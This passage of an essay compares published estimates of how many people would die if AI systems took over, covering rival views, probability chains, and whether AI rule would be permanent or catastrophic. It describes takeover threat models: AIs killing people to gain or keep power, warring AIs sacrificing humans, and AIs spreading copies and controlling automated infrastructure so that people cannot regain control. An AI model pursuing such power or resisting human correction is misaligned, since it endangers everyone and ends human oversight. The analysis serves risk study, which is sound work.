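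Even if AIs cared slightly about people, that would do little to prevent deaths from the other two causes. AIs might kill people to win power or to keep power they have only partly secured, and earlier failed attempts could kill many more. Or AIs might actively want people dead or drastically changed, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in their training.

| Cause | Average share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
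|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% | 5% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | No average given; 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

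### Whether slight concern would save anyone

One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an AI with slight concern for humans might still give up nothing to keep them alive. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that mildly preferred living humans to dead ones might much prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a small share of whatever one has, and that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That is true of most people, but the reader doubts that it carries over to AIs that learn by trial and reward.

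Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that concern can take a great many forms, few of them good for us. People who love nature might still eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that liked having humans around might likewise keep a version of us that it had edited to its taste. Or it might give nearly equal weight to every living thing and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

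Greenblatt already counts drastic editing as death, so he mostly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how often an AI's concern for people would respect what they want. He thinks a weak preference for respecting people's wishes is reasonably likely to appear without special effort. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a narrow target that developers in a hurry will miss. Watching today's models can't settle this, because friendly behaviour from a system with little power is compatible with both views.

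Paul Christiano argues that AIs at war with each other might sacrifice people for speed, even if most AIs would rather spare them. In a reply to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he points out that a few days' head start adds almost nothing to the total resources AIs will ever have, but could decide which of two warring AIs gets them. He thinks this is the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover, and he puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%.

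### Rival estimates

Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that any one of several reasons would be enough for an indifferent AI to kill us. It could burn plants and animals for energy. If it enclosed the sun to collect all its light, Earth would freeze. People who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, which could threaten the first. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when AIs use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

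On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls this outcome "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, but adds that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares mean it the way someone would shout "you'll die" at a friend about to drink poison. Soares also grants that an AI might store people's minds and sell them to aliens. Their argument is convincing for an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and Greenblatt agrees with them about such an AI. They have done less to show that an AI would almost certainly be completely indifferent, or care about people only in ways that don't help them.

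In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin predicts that either very few people would die or nearly everyone would. He argues that people would fight rather than let the oceans boil, and that they would either stop the AI early or be exterminated as a threat. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies, since current models that defy people often do so in a deluded or malicious persona.

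Levin's figures are 29% for extinction or a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo, 8% for a death toll between 1% and 99% of humanity, and 63% for less than 1%. Given takeover, Levin says, about 89% of people die on average. That follows if takeover covers only the first two groups and half of humanity dies in the second:

(29% + 8% × 0.5) ÷ 37% ≈ 89%.

This calculation leaves out all takeovers that kill almost no one. If a third of the 63% were cases in which AIs quietly gained all power, the average would fall to about 57%, close to Greenblatt's 50%. So Levin and Greenblatt may disagree more about which outcomes count as a takeover than about how deadly AIs would be.

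Levin's point about extremes still matters for anyone who ends the chains at a death toll. If takeovers kill half of humanity on average because each one kills about half, every takeover passes the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. If the average is the same but half of takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill nobody, only half pass it.

William MacAskill is more optimistic. In the discussion of Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he estimated that if AIs disempower humanity, the chance that the species survives past 2100 is perhaps 80% or more. He thinks AIs could sustain some humans with a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so the species could survive if just a few AIs cared a little about people or wanted them for experiments.

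### Extending the takeover chain to extinction

Carlsmith's first five premises give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070. Multiplying by Greenblatt's 25% gives

0.054 × 0.25 ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4%.

This illustration combines two people's numbers, and neither has endorsed the result. The table repeats the calculation using the other views of the last link.

| Whose view of the last link | Chance of extinction, given takeover | Result |
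|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Up to about 20%, by 2100 | Up to about 1.1% |
| Greenblatt | 25% | About 1.4% |
| Levin | 78%, including a tiny captive remnant | About 4.2% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Close to 100% | About 5.4% |

Carlsmith and Greenblatt define takeover differently. Carlsmith's definition allows AIs to gain power mostly by selling useful goods and services, but Greenblatt excludes takeovers in which AIs gain power through trade and largely keep their side of the deals. Those takeovers are probably less deadly, so 25% may be too high for the mix of takeovers Carlsmith counts. The 1.4% also isn't a probability of extinction by 2070, because Carlsmith's disempowerment happens by then but Greenblatt allows another 300 years for people to die out.

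Greenblatt has also revised his own estimates. In the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first put the chance of extinction, given takeover, at one third, then revised the chance that more than 99% of people die to about 20%. After publishing his notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to about 35%. Even one person's estimate of the chance of mass death given takeover can therefore shift by a factor of nearly two with small changes in how they imagine an AI's motives.

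Greenblatt thinks such differences should rarely change what anyone does. Learning that the chance of extinction after a takeover was 90% rather than 10% "probably shouldn't alter your actions much", because humans would lose control of the future in either case. This is right for people whose estimates stop at permanent disempowerment, since they don't use the chance of extinction. It is also nearly right for people who count expected deaths. The earlier figure of 4.6 million expected deaths a year assumed 50%, the same as Greenblatt's estimate, and Levin's 89% would raise it only to about 8 million.

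For someone who counts only extinction, the last link can change the result by a factor of four. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that most people care far more about whether their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them that death is nearly certain when it isn't would mislead them. At least one practical choice also depends on how many people would die. A rogue AI might start a pandemic in a failed takeover attempt, and Greenblatt notes that some measures could save lives in such attempts without preventing a later takeover.

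### What would stop people from regaining control

Carlsmith lists advantages that would help AIs keep power as well as win it. They could store copies of themselves in many places, which might weaken nuclear deterrence, since it depends on knowing where to retaliate. Biological weapons wouldn't hurt them. They could control automated factories, vehicles and power grids more easily than ones that need human workers, and the more automation there was, the less people could achieve by going on strike.

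People would have some advantages too. Most of the world's infrastructure suits human needs, and some AI systems might still obey humans. Misaligned AIs might also fight one another, which could give people an ally or an opportunity. But rivalry among AIs wouldn't by itself put humans back in charge. Carlsmith's test is whether nearly all humans are left out of power, regardless of how many AIs hold it.

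Surveillance could make a revolt hopeless. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival AI. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* replies that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person fed. If the reader is right, AIs have less reason to kill us, but also less reason to fear that we'll ever take power back. People have little hope of regaining control if Soares is right either, because nobody will be left to try.

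A contested takeover by weaker AIs could kill more people than a smooth one but cause less permanent loss. Greenblatt expects AIs without total dominance to have more reason to kill, because people could still threaten them.

A takeover could also stop partway, with people and AIs sharing power. Carlsmith doubts that this would last if the AIs had long-term goals, because they would still have the incentive and opportunity to gain more. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online survey from the end of 2025, includes a scenario with another kind of partial loss, in which an AI shelters about a thousand people while its expansion overheats the planet. Their descendants eventually repopulate Earth, but the AI has taken the rest of the universe.

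Over long periods, even a small chance of reversal adds up. If people had a constant 1% chance per century of regaining control, AI rule would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. For takeover to be permanent, the chance of reversal has to keep falling. If it were 10% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, AI rule would have about an 81% chance of never ending. These rates are invented, but a falling rate is more plausible if AIs are spreading through space and improving their technology while people do neither.

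### Whether permanence needs its own link

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that AIs disempower humanity permanently, so his 40% covers both gaining power and keeping it. One could split it into a 50% chance that AIs take over and an 80% chance that they then never lose control, which still multiply to 40%. Multiplying his 5.4% by another 80% for permanence would count the same doubt twice.

Other estimates don't specify that takeover is permanent, so they need to be multiplied by the chance that it is. Greenblatt defines takeover as seizing effectively all power and doesn't say for how long. Christiano's 22% was also for takeover of any kind. If AI rule had an 80% chance of being permanent, the chance of permanent disempowerment would be about 18%.

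Permanence also affects how AI takeover compares with takeover by humans. The chain based on *AI-Enabled Coups* had a separate link for control that never ends, and the invented 50% for that link halved the total. A fair comparison includes permanence in both estimates or in neither. Otherwise, human takeover appears less dangerous only because its estimate accounts for the chance that the rulers lose power.

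### Whether disempowerment must be a catastrophe

Some people would accept or even welcome AI rule. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. They also cite a report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds.

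Yudkowsky and Soares would like humanity to build superintelligence one day and would value a universe full of strange minds, so their reply doesn't rest on favouring humans. But they doubt that an AI built in haste would be conscious in the way that matters, or would want to create other beings that were. In a story by Soares, an AI fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch.

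Carlsmith rejects the hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind will come to pursue what is right, pointing out that a program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it gets smarter. He mentions other possible grounds for optimism, such as AIs that are partly aligned or can feel pleasure, but doesn't examine them. He also thinks sharing power with AIs may eventually be the right path, provided people choose it knowingly.

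Whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition. If the term means the loss of humanity's potential, and potential means the best future still possible, a takeover might not count, because the AIs could create a wonderful future if they wanted to. Carlsmith sees the same problem with a totalitarian regime. He prefers to ask which futures are realistic, and gives a 95% chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

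The hardest case is an AI that governs well. *Quick polls on AGI doom* describes one that takes control without bloodshed, blocks rival AIs and human settlement of space with a light touch, and makes people much better off. Someone who counts deaths would see no catastrophe, and might see a large improvement if the AI cured diseases. Someone who cares about the long-term future could see an enormous loss, since humanity would never settle space. People who value self-government would object even if they expected to live well, and they would also worry that nobody could remove the AI if its rule later turned bad.

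Of the 21 people who answered the survey's question about the mildest outcome they would call doom, about 80% didn't count disempowerment. The sample is tiny and self-selected, so it is weak evidence of wider opinion. One respondent put the chance of mass death from advanced AI at 15% and the chance of disempowerment without mass death at 60%, so that person's "p(doom)" is 15% if disempowerment doesn't count as doom and 75% if it does.

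Carlsmith's 95% probability that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe barely lowers his total. Someone who gave AIs an even chance of governing well would get 2.7%, still about twice the 1.4% for extinction.
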